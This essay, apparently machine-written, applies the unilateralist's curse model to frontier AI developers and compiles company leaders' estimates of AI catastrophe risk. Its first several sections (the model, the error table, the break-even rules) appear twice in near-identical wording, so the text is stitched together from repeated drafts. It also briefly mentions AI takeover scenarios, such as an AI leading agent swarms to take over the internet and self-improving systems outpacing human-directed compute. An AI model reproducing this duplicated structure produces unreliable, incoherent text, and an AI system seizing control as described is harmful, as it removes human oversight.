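# How frontier AI developers differ in their estimates of catastrophic risk, and whose judgement sets the industry's pace

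## What the unilateralist's curse predicts about AI developers

The people who run and staff frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Several of these companies can build or release a risky model without asking the others, so it matters whose estimate governs what the industry does. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how groups form beliefs and act on them, offers one answer, called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic actor decides, so somebody takes the step more often than is good.

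### The developers and their estimates

In late 2026 two American companies share the lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026). The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Google is close behind, with a score of 166 for Gemini 4 Argon in October, according to an earlier *Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026). *四位掌权者，四种命运* (2026), from the Chinese business site TMTPost, counted xAI, which had merged with SpaceX, as the fourth American giant. The main Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. They win users with lower prices, while OpenAI and Anthropic take in about ten times as much revenue,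 according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (2026). The longest lead Epoch AI found was that of OpenAI's GPT-4, which topped the index for roughly a year from March 2023. The next longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Because leads are short, more than one company is usually close to being able to take the next step.

A catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, said that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). That estimate specifies both an outcome and a time limit. Many estimates lack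 one or the other, and the number varies a good deal with the wording. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper about rival states, cites median forecasts of around 5 percent for total human extinction, but also earlier surveys with a cumulative 31 percent for outcomes that are bad or extremely bad. Two people who give those two figures may not disagree, because the figures cover different outcomes.

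### How the model works

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates the problem with an imagined case. Twenty nations can each cool the planet by putting sulphate aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for everybody.

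In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a step has a true value, V*, which is its contribution to the common good and is the same whoever takes the step. V* may be negative, and nobody can observe it directly. Each of n actors sees V* plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another and as likely to be too high as too low. An actor takes the step if its own estimate is above zero, and the step happens if at least one actor takes it.

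Now suppose the step is in fact a bad one, and let q be the chance that a single actor's error is large enough to make it look good. That actor holds back with probability 1 − q. All n actors hold back with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If a step's true value is −1 and actors' errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an actor wrongly takes the step only when its error exceeds +1, which has a probability of about 0.16. With five actors, the chance that at least one acts rises to about 0.58 (1 − 0.84⁵), even though each actor's judgement is no worse. If the same five decided by majority vote, they would approve the step only about 3 percent of the time, because the vote in effect depends on the middle estimate rather than the highest.

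The chance that at least one actor takes a harmful step rises with the number of actors and the spread of error in their estimates. The table gives this chance for a step whose true value is −1.

| Number of actors | Spread of error 0.5 | Spread of error 1 | Spread of error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 4% | 29% | 52% |
| 5 | 11% | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% | 98% |

The most optimistic of five actors will, on average, overestimate the true value by 1.16 standard deviations. If the true value is −1 and the standard deviation is 1, the highest estimate averages about +0.16, just enough to act on. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the highest estimate averages about −0.42, and usually nobody takes the step. For AI, the spread of estimates probably matters more than the number of developers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, but they have little past experience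 to bring their estimates closer together.

The assumption that developers' errors are independent is the one most likely to exaggerate the effect. Developers read much of the same research and hire from one another, so they all share some errors. If every actor made the same error, five actors would be no more dangerous than one, and the figure would fall back to 16 percent.

The curse does harm only when the step is a bad one. If the true value is +1, at least one of five actors will almost certainly take the step, which is the right outcome, whereas a lone actor would miss it about 16 percent of the time. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this point with historical cases such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule against acting alone might not have had a net positive effect in the past. The model therefore describes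 what happens if building a more capable AI system is a mistake, but it can't establish that it is one.

Actors can largely escape the curse by allowing for it when they decide. Such an actor reassesses its estimate as if everyone else had judged the step bad, because its own choice matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate, for one set of assumptions, that each of two actors should then act only if its estimate of the step's value is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to bidding below one's own valuation at an auction. Armstrong adds that institutions already contain the problem in many fields, but not reliably for tail risks, under-regulated areas or new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

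### From a probability to a decision

The model uses estimates of value, while interviewers ask AI executives for probabilities. The two are connected because an actor goes ahead if the benefit it expects, B, exceeds the probability of catastrophe, p, multiplied by the loss, L. The break-even probability is therefore B/L.

If a step has a benefit of 1 unit and a catastrophe does 10 units of harm, the step breaks even at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If the true risk is 20 percent, the step's expected value is 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1. If developers' estimates of the risk scatter around 20 percent with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, their estimates of the value scatter around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, as in the worked example. About one developer in six would put the risk below 10 percent and go ahead, and with five developers there is a 58 percent chance that at least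 one does.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, writes out a fuller version of the rule. A developer that wins the whole market spends I on the system, gains V if the system turns out safe, and suffers D if it does not. Considered on its own, deployment pays only if

(1 − p)V − pD − I > 0.

Unlike the simple rule, this one assumes that a catastrophe also forfeits the prize. If we ignore the investment and set D at 10, the prize must be worth more than about 1.1 at a risk of 10 percent and more than 2.5 at 20 percent, so doubling the risk more than doubles the prize needed to justify it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies the same kind of comparison to states. In its model, they hold back once the potential damage from the catastrophe outweighs the expected payoff of the race.

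Two actors with the same p may act differently under either rule. Suppose two developers both put the risk at 10 percent and value the benefits of advanced AI at 2. One sets the loss at 10, so its break-even point is 20 percent and it builds. The other sets the loss at 100, perhaps because it counts all the future generations who would never live, so its break-even point is 2 percent and it stops. They could also differ over whose benefits count, or over what happens if they abstain. A developer that expects its rivals to build the same system regardless will count only the risk it adds itself.

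Testing the curse with p(doom) figures is complicated because, in the model, the actor who decides is the one with the highest estimate of *value*, who need not have the lowest estimate of risk. A chief executive could give an alarming figure and still be the most eager to proceed if they expected enough cures and wealth. Ranking developers by worry is a reasonable proxy for ranking them by eagerness only if they weigh gains and losses in roughly similar ways. I doubt their weightings match exactly, but the public record contains their probabilities and few of their valuations.

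## What the unilateralist's curse predicts about AI developers

The people who run and staff frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Several of these companies can build or release a risky model without asking the others, so it matters whose estimate governs what the industry does. One answer comes from the unilateralist's curse, a result in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how groups form beliefs and act on them. It holds that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, somebody takes it more often than is good, because the most optimistic actor decides.

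### The developers and their estimates

In late 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, share the lead. In November their models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark results (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Google is not far behind, with a score of 166 for Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). The Chinese business site TMTPost counted xAI, which had merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as the fourth American giant (*四位掌权者，四种命运*, 2026).

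The main Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Chinese models win users with lower prices, while OpenAI and Anthropic take in about ten times the revenue, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (2026). The longest lead Epoch AI found on the index was that of OpenAI's GPT-4, which lasted roughly a year from March 2023. The next longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. So more than one company is usually within reach of the next step.

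A catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, said that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His estimate specifies an outcome and a time limit, but many estimates lack one or the other, and the number varies considerably with the wording. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper about rival states, cites median forecasts of around 5 percent for total human extinction and earlier surveys with a cumulative 31 percent for outcomes that are bad or extremely bad. Because these figures describe different outcomes, one person could give the first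 and another the second without disagreeing.

### How the model works

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates the problem with an imagined case. Twenty nations can each cool the planet by putting sulphate aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. One estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for everybody.

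In the model, a step has a true value, V*, which is its contribution to the common good and is the same whoever takes it. V* may be negative, and nobody can observe it directly. Each of n actors estimates V* with a random error. The errors are independent of one another and no more likely to be too high than too low. An actor takes the step if its own estimate is above zero, and one actor is enough for the step to happen.

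Now suppose the step is in fact a bad one, and let q be the chance that a single actor's error is large enough to make it look good. That actor holds back with probability 1 − q. All n actors hold back with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If a step's true value is −1 and each actor's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, an actor will wrongly judge the step worthwhile only when its error exceeds +1, which has a probability of about 0.16. With five actors who can each take the step alone, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 0.42. The chance that at least one acts is therefore about 0.58, even though no actor's judgement is worse. A majority vote among the same five would approve the step only about 3 percent of the time, because a vote in effect follows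 the middle estimate, whereas unilateral action depends on the highest.

The chance that at least one actor takes a harmful step rises with the number of actors and the spread of error in their estimates. The table shows this chance for a step whose true value is −1, with the spread measured in standard deviations.

| Number of actors | Spread of error 0.5 | Spread of error 1 | Spread of error 2 |
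|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 4% | 29% | 52% |
| 5 | 11% | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% | 98% |

The most optimistic of five actors overestimates the true value of a step by 1.16 standard deviations on average. If the true value is −1 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about +0.16, just enough to act on. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the highest estimate averages about −0.42, and usually no one takes the step. For AI, the spread of estimates probably matters more than the number of developers, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and little past experience to bring their estimates closer together.

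The assumption that actors' errors are independent is the one most likely to exaggerate the effect. Developers read much of the same research and hire from one another, so they presumably share some of their errors. If every actor made the same error, five actors would be no more dangerous than one, and the figure would fall back to 16 percent.

The curse applies only to bad steps. If the true value is +1, at least one of five actors will almost always take the step, which is the right outcome, whereas a lone actor would miss it about 16 percent of the time. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this point with historical cases such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that a general rule against acting alone might not have done net good in the past. The model therefore describes what happens if building a more capable AI system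 is a mistake, but can't establish that it is one.

Actors can largely escape the curse by allowing for it when they decide. An actor's choice makes a difference only if all the others have judged the step bad, so each actor assumes that they have and asks how far to trust its own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate, for one set of assumptions, that two such actors should each go ahead only if they estimate the step's value at above 0.54, and four only if they estimate it at above 1. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares this to bidders who bid below their own valuation. Armstrong adds that institutions already contain the problem in many fields, but less so for tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

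### From a probability to a decision

The model uses estimates of value, while interviewers ask AI executives for probabilities. Under a simple rule that connects the two, an actor goes ahead if the benefit it expects, B, exceeds the probability of catastrophe, p, multiplied by the loss, L. The break-even probability is therefore B divided by L.

If a step brings a benefit of 1 unit and a catastrophe would do 10 units of harm, the step breaks even at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If the true risk is 20 percent, the step's value is 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1. If developers' estimates of the risk scatter around 20 percent with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, their estimates of the value scatter around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, as in the worked example. About one developer in six would then put the risk below 10 percent and go ahead, and with five developers there is a 58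 percent chance that at least one does.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, writes out a fuller version of the rule. A developer that wins the whole market spends I on the system, gains V if the system turns out safe, and suffers D if it does not. Considered on its own, deployment pays only if

(1 − p)V − pD − I > 0.

Unlike the simple rule, this one includes the investment and counts the prize as lost in a catastrophe. If I is zero and D is 10, the prize must be worth more than about 1.1 to justify a 10 percent risk and more than 2.5 to justify a 20 percent risk, so doubling the risk more than doubles the prize required. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes the same kind of comparison for states, with a threshold at the point where the potential cost of catastrophe outweighs the expected payoff of the race.

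Two actors with the same p may act differently under either rule. For example, two developers might both put the risk at 10 percent. One values the benefits of advanced AI at 2 and the loss at 10, so its break-even point is 20 percent and it builds. The other agrees about the benefits but sets the loss at 100, perhaps because it counts the future generations who would never live. Its break-even point is 2 percent, so it stops. They could also differ over whose benefits count, or over what happens if they abstain. A developer that expects its rivals to build the same system regardless may count only the risk it adds.

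Testing the curse with p(doom) figures is complicated because, in the model, the actor who decides is the one with the highest estimate of *value*, who need not have the lowest estimate of risk. A chief executive could give an alarming figure and still be the most eager to proceed, if they expected enough cures and wealth. Ranking developers by worry approximates ranking them by eagerness only if they weigh gains and losses in roughly similar ways. They may well not, but executives publicly state probabilities far more often than estimates of value.

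### The claim about AI

Applied to AI, the model makes a testable prediction that practice should follow the lowest estimate of risk among the developers able to take a step, not the median estimate. Suppose five developers share a break-even point of 10 percent and put the risk at 5, 15, 20, 25 and 35 percent. The developer with the lowest estimate takes the step, even though the median is twice the break-even point. The step would still happen if the other four doubled their estimates, but not if the lowest estimate rose from 5 to 12 percent. Practice should therefore change little when cautious developers grow more cautious, but change a lot when an unworried newcomer arrives or the least worried developer changes its mind.

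A fast pace alone is little evidence that the developer with the lowest risk estimate sets it. If every developer's estimate is below its break-even point, all of them go ahead, and the outcome is the same whether the lowest or the median estimate determines the pace. Cases are informative only when at least one capable developer judges that a step isn't worth the risk and holds back.

Some of the model's assumptions fit the industry poorly. One is that every actor aims at the common good. A reader of *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* pointed out in a comment that the conclusion no longer follows if actors have different values or hidden incentives. AI companies have revenue at stake. Another assumption is that a step is equally good or bad whoever takes it, whereas a developer may think that a powerful system is safer in its own hands than in a rival's. Tan builds that belief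 into a model of the race and calls the result the "unilateralist's curse", although its prediction is close to the reverse of the original. In Tan's model, the actors most worried about catastrophe and about their rivals' safeguards have the strongest incentive to race.

An optimistic company can't decide alone to release a model if the release also needs government approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring such approval before an advanced model is released would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If several bodies each hold a veto, the curse is reversed and the most pessimistic of them decides. But American approval rules don't bind a developer in China. Bostrom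 and colleagues foresaw that national laws in general would recreate the problem among nations, because the nation most optimistic about a step is the most likely to allow it.

### Three senses of setting the pace

A developer can set the pace by reaching a capability first, by releasing it first, or by setting the safety standard that others match. Different companies could do each of these, and evidence about one may support the opposite conclusion from evidence about another.

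The claim predicts that the least worried developer, meaning the one whose leaders or staff show the least concern on the measure used, will tend to *reach a capability first*. Finding that the leading companies are more worried than those behind them would count against the claim. But who gets there first doesn't depend only on belief. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, so an unworried Chinese developer might trail just because it has fewer chips. A fair comparison needs developers with similar resources and some knowledge of what companies have built but not released. In September 2026, for example, as Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than its best public one, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

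The unilateralist's curse best fits *releasing first*, above all the release of open weights, a model's trained parameters, which anyone can then run or alter. Nobody can recall such a release, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is sharper for irreversible steps. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes China's developers as working in a heavily open-weight ecosystem. The curse predicts that more worried developers will withhold a capability they have because of its risks, and that a less worried developer will then release it. The prediction fails if the more worried companies release first, or if a capability they withhold stays unavailable for years although others could supply it.

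In October Mantell and Stewart found that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, caution among the leading developers gains roughly half a year before an equivalent model is out of anyone's control. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model's release would be an instance of the curse only if other developers had judged releasing such abilities to be a mistake and refrained.

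The original model does not fully explain how the least careful developer could set the industry's safety standard. It fits cases where one actor's decision affects everyone directly, as when one nation's aerosols cool the whole planet, but one company's lax testing does not directly make another company's models less safe. Other developers would have to lower their own standards in response, either because being stricter loses them business or because they conclude that their restraint no longer prevents much harm. Evidence for this would be a worried company loosening its safety framework, the published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards or pauses, after a less worried rival has gone ahead without comparable protections. Evidence against it would be careful companies keeping their rules for years alongside laxer rivals, or laxer companies copying the stricter rules.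 Even a clear case of loosening would not establish the cause, since a company under commercial pressure might do the same whatever its rivals believed about the risk. Most of the evidence about the cause would come from the reasons companies give for a change and from whether the rival actually moved first.

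## What the leaders of AI companies say the risk is

Two people who run frontier developers have given traceable percentages for the chance of an AI catastrophe: Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Most of the others speak of danger without giving a number, play it down, or say very little in public. This makes the unilateralist's curse hard to test, because the model depends on the lowest estimate in the industry and the leaders who sound least worried haven't given a number.

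### The statements and their origins

Journalists often shorten these estimates or repeat them without a date. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which Axios repeated in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent for a "catastrophic outcome", with no date or occasion, and Musk's as around 20 percent. Musk's estimate goes back at least to a summit in Saudi Arabia in October 2024, where he spoke of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad", so the 20 percent that people usually quote is the top of his range.

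The Saudi remark appears in the Future of Life Institute's compilation of statements by company leaders up to November 2025. The institute is a nonprofit whose president wants governments to pause advanced AI development, so it is not neutral, but the compilation names the original outlet for nearly every quotation.

The institute does not list the figure of about 10 percent that people sometimes attribute to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. It instead quotes him as saying at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have no traceable percentage either. Both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which calls for action against extinction from AI, so both presumably put the risk above zero. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune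 in August 2026 that the risk is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing (Royle, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave a ranking instead of a probability that month, in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*.

The table gives each leader's traceable estimate of the risk or, where there is none, a public statement or position that bears on it.

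| Leader | Statement | Outcome named | Time horizon | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 2025, to Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | "Catastrophic outcome" | None | Undated, second-hand in Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None | October 2024, in Future of Life Institute |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No figure; "unknown waters" | None | None | 2026, to Axios |
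| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No figure; AI could be "terribly destructive" | None | None | 2025, in Future of Life Institute |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | No figure; AI "can and should be regulated" | None | None | 2025, in Future of Life Institute |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | "Not zero" | Human extinction | None | August 2026, in Royle |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | No traceable figure; biggest risk "could be missing out" | None | None | February 2025, in Future of Life Institute |
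| Mustafa Suleyman, then Inflection AI, later Microsoft | No figure; signed the extinction statement | Human extinction | None | 2023, Center for AI Safety |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No figure; centralisation worries him more than other risks | Concentrated control of AI | None | August 2026, to Axios |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs, formerly Meta | "A lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust | "Doom", undefined | None | 2026, in Axios |
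| Peng Zhang, Z.ai | No figure; signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now | None | None | October 2025, in Future of Life Institute |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Rarely speaks in public | None | None | 2025, in Future of Life Institute |
| Heads of Alibaba's AI business | Rarely address extreme risk | None | None | 2025, in Future of Life Institute |
| Heads of Moonshot | No traceable statement | None | None | None |

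The silence of Chinese AI leaders is weak evidence that they are unconcerned. Reuters reported in January 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. When a DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, spoke at a state-backed conference that November, he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, though he described the end of human work, not extinction. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has gone further than most of his American counterparts by signing a statement that calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it.

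### The 2023 extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading developers, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, all signed it. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and two of its other co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, also signed. OpenAI's signatories included Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The Future of Life Institute records no signature from Meta's leadership, though a research scientist at Meta AI signed.

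The sentence gives no probability or date and doesn't commit its signatories to any particular action. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could sign in good faith, since with eight billion people alive that is an expected loss of eight million lives. A signature therefore shows that someone takes the subject seriously, but not whether they estimate the risk at 1 percent or 25 percent.

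### How the statements moved

Altman's estimates have moved the most. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as quoted in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. Later that year he said that AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world. Taken literally, that is an estimate above 50 percent, although he then joked that there would be great companies in the meantime.

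In 2023 Sam Altman spoke of "lights out for all of us", wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential, and urged the Senate to introduce federal licensing and external audits. By May 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. His essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published that year, predicted that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". In November 2025 OpenAI still described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic, and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study them. In 2026 Altman told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

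It's hard to say how far his estimate changed. He may have been reassured by language models that mostly follow instructions, which few people expected in 2015. He may also have adjusted his tone to suit investors and legislators. His position on regulation changed more clearly, as he went from calling for licences to opposing approvals in two years.

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and told senators in 2023 that the chance of it killing everyone was "above zero". By August 2026, Royle reports, he was predicting such abundance that money wouldn't matter in 2036. The two positions are compatible, since a 10 to 20 percent chance of disaster leaves an 80 to 90 percent chance of something better. Amodei has also shifted his emphasis back and forth, publishing an essay on AI's benefits in 2024 and one on its nightmare scenarios in January 2026. That September he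 warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Zuckerberg used to dismiss the subject. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In 2024 he described deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk, but agreed that the worry about bioweapons made sense. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter he signed in July 2025, framed the choice as between AI that empowers individuals and AI that replaces large parts of society. A year later he wrote about existential risk at length.

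### The case for low concern

Zuckerberg's manifesto of 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, is the fullest argument by any head of a large developer that the usual fears are misplaced. He accepts that AI might become powerful enough to endanger humanity, but he disagrees about the remedy.

Zuckerberg writes that people want different things and no system can serve everyone's opposing values at once, so a single benevolent superintelligence is impossible and perfecting one is the wrong goal. He argues that safety has to come from a balance of power, as it does in a democracy. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. Similarly, one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, defenders would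 find and repair the weaknesses first. In his view, the most dangerous course is for a leading lab to train powerful models and keep them for itself, however responsible its reasons.

Zuckerberg also argues that if billions of people let AI agents handle their private affairs, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests, because people won't give that role to an agent they don't trust. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He adds that rivals copy innovations within months, so a two-month lead is very valuable, and that any policy that delays American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead.

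Zuckerberg's best comparison is probably the one with hacking. Software defenders can use the same tools as attackers, and they can fix a flaw once for everyone. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who is no admirer of Zuckerberg, agrees that shared access to open AI systems is important for protection against AI-assisted hacking.

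The argument is much weaker for harms that a single person can cause and nobody can undo. Suppose a billion people have access to a model that could help design a pathogen, and one in ten million of them would use it to kill on a large scale. That is a hundred people, and the defence has to stop every one. Zuckerberg answers that biological attacks have been rare even though the means have existed for decades, and that society should adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples". He would also control the physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. Platformer's columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, objects that the manifesto has no answer if the first example is itself a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic.

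Users' trust in an AI system also doesn't establish that it is aligned. Users who can tell whether an agent booked the right flight still can't easily tell how it would behave if it had far more power, which is the situation the worried developers have in mind.

In the manifesto, Zuckerberg raises a difficulty about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. He supposes that a self-improving system might get a hundred times more intelligence from each unit of power. At that rate, a system running on 1 percent of the world's computing capacity would match the other 99 percent. He proposes that developers reserve the large majority of capacity for goals that people set. But that capacity would keep its advantage only if it gained as much in efficiency, which requires several labs to make the breakthrough at about the same time or share it quickly.

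A one-month delay matters a lot if the American lead is two months, and less if the lead is longer. Zuckerberg acknowledges this, writing that taking more time over new risks may lead to safer solutions where American labs are more than a few months ahead. He also proposes that labs give the government early versions of their models during training, and says that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for its releases.

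Meta would profit from much of this programme, as Platformer points out. The company wants to build data centres quickly, release open-weight models and train on other companies' outputs, and the manifesto recommends policies that would help it do all three. This is a reason to check the arguments closely, but it doesn't refute them.

Zuckerberg does not say in the manifesto that catastrophe is improbable. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss, and someone could hold that view and still put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent. In the terms of the unilateralist's curse, he places a high value on releasing models widely, partly because he thinks withholding them is dangerous too. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs, comes closer to simply thinking the risk is low. In 2024 he called the existential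 threat "complete B.S." and said that such worries could wait until somebody had at least a hint of how to build a machine smarter than a cat.

### What the figures measure

"Doom" means human extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control over society. Reporters blur the difference further. Axios describes Amodei's 10 to 25 percent as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes it as the chance of AI destroying humanity. Royle interprets Amodei's "really, really badly" as a statement about our existence, though things could go that badly with most people still alive, for instance under a lasting dictatorship.

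The difference could be large. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a forecast for bad or extremely bad outcomes that is roughly six times as high as the one it cites for extinction. If the same ratio held for Amodei, his 25 percent would imply about a 4 percent chance of extinction. That figure only illustrates how much the wording can matter, because the two forecasts came from different surveys and Amodei may divide the outcomes quite differently.

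Time horizons have a similar effect. Royle reports the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, as a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades. Spread evenly, that is about 3 to 7 percent per decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance above 10 percent within *one* decade or, at a constant rate, 27 percent or more over three. On this assumption, Hubinger's figure is higher than even the top of Hinton's range, although the two estimates sound similar. A constant rate is crude, since most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence.

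Some estimates also depend on a condition. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Calculating an overall risk from such a statement requires multiplying by the probability of the condition. For example, if the chance of losing control in that case were 80 percent, and the chance that developers go ahead without the better alignment were 25 percent, the overall risk would be 20 percent. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that conditions, time horizons and definitions vary, and advises caution in direct comparisons.

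The leaders of AI companies disagree much less than they appear to when only comparable estimates are considered. The estimates in Axios range from 10 percent to 99.99 percent, the latter from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Neither Yampolskiy nor Hinton runs a frontier developer, which leaves Amodei and Musk. Both spoke of things going badly and set no time limit. The midpoints of their ranges are 17.5 percent for Amodei and 15 percent for Musk. If Amodei's single figure of 25 percent replaces his range, the gap is 10 points. No head of a frontier developer has a traceable percentage for extinction alone.

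However, this narrow gap is weak evidence about the industry, because leaders who are worried are more likely to volunteer a number. With 25 percent for Amodei and 15 for Musk, the standard deviation is about 7 points. If one more leader privately believed the risk was 1 percent, including that leader would raise it to about 12. The calculation for five developers in the previous section assumed 10. The actual spread could therefore easily be large enough for the curse to operate, but the evidence for that comes from remarks such as LeCun's, not from the percentages. Even LeCun's comparison with nuclear holocaust can't be converted into a percentage without an estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

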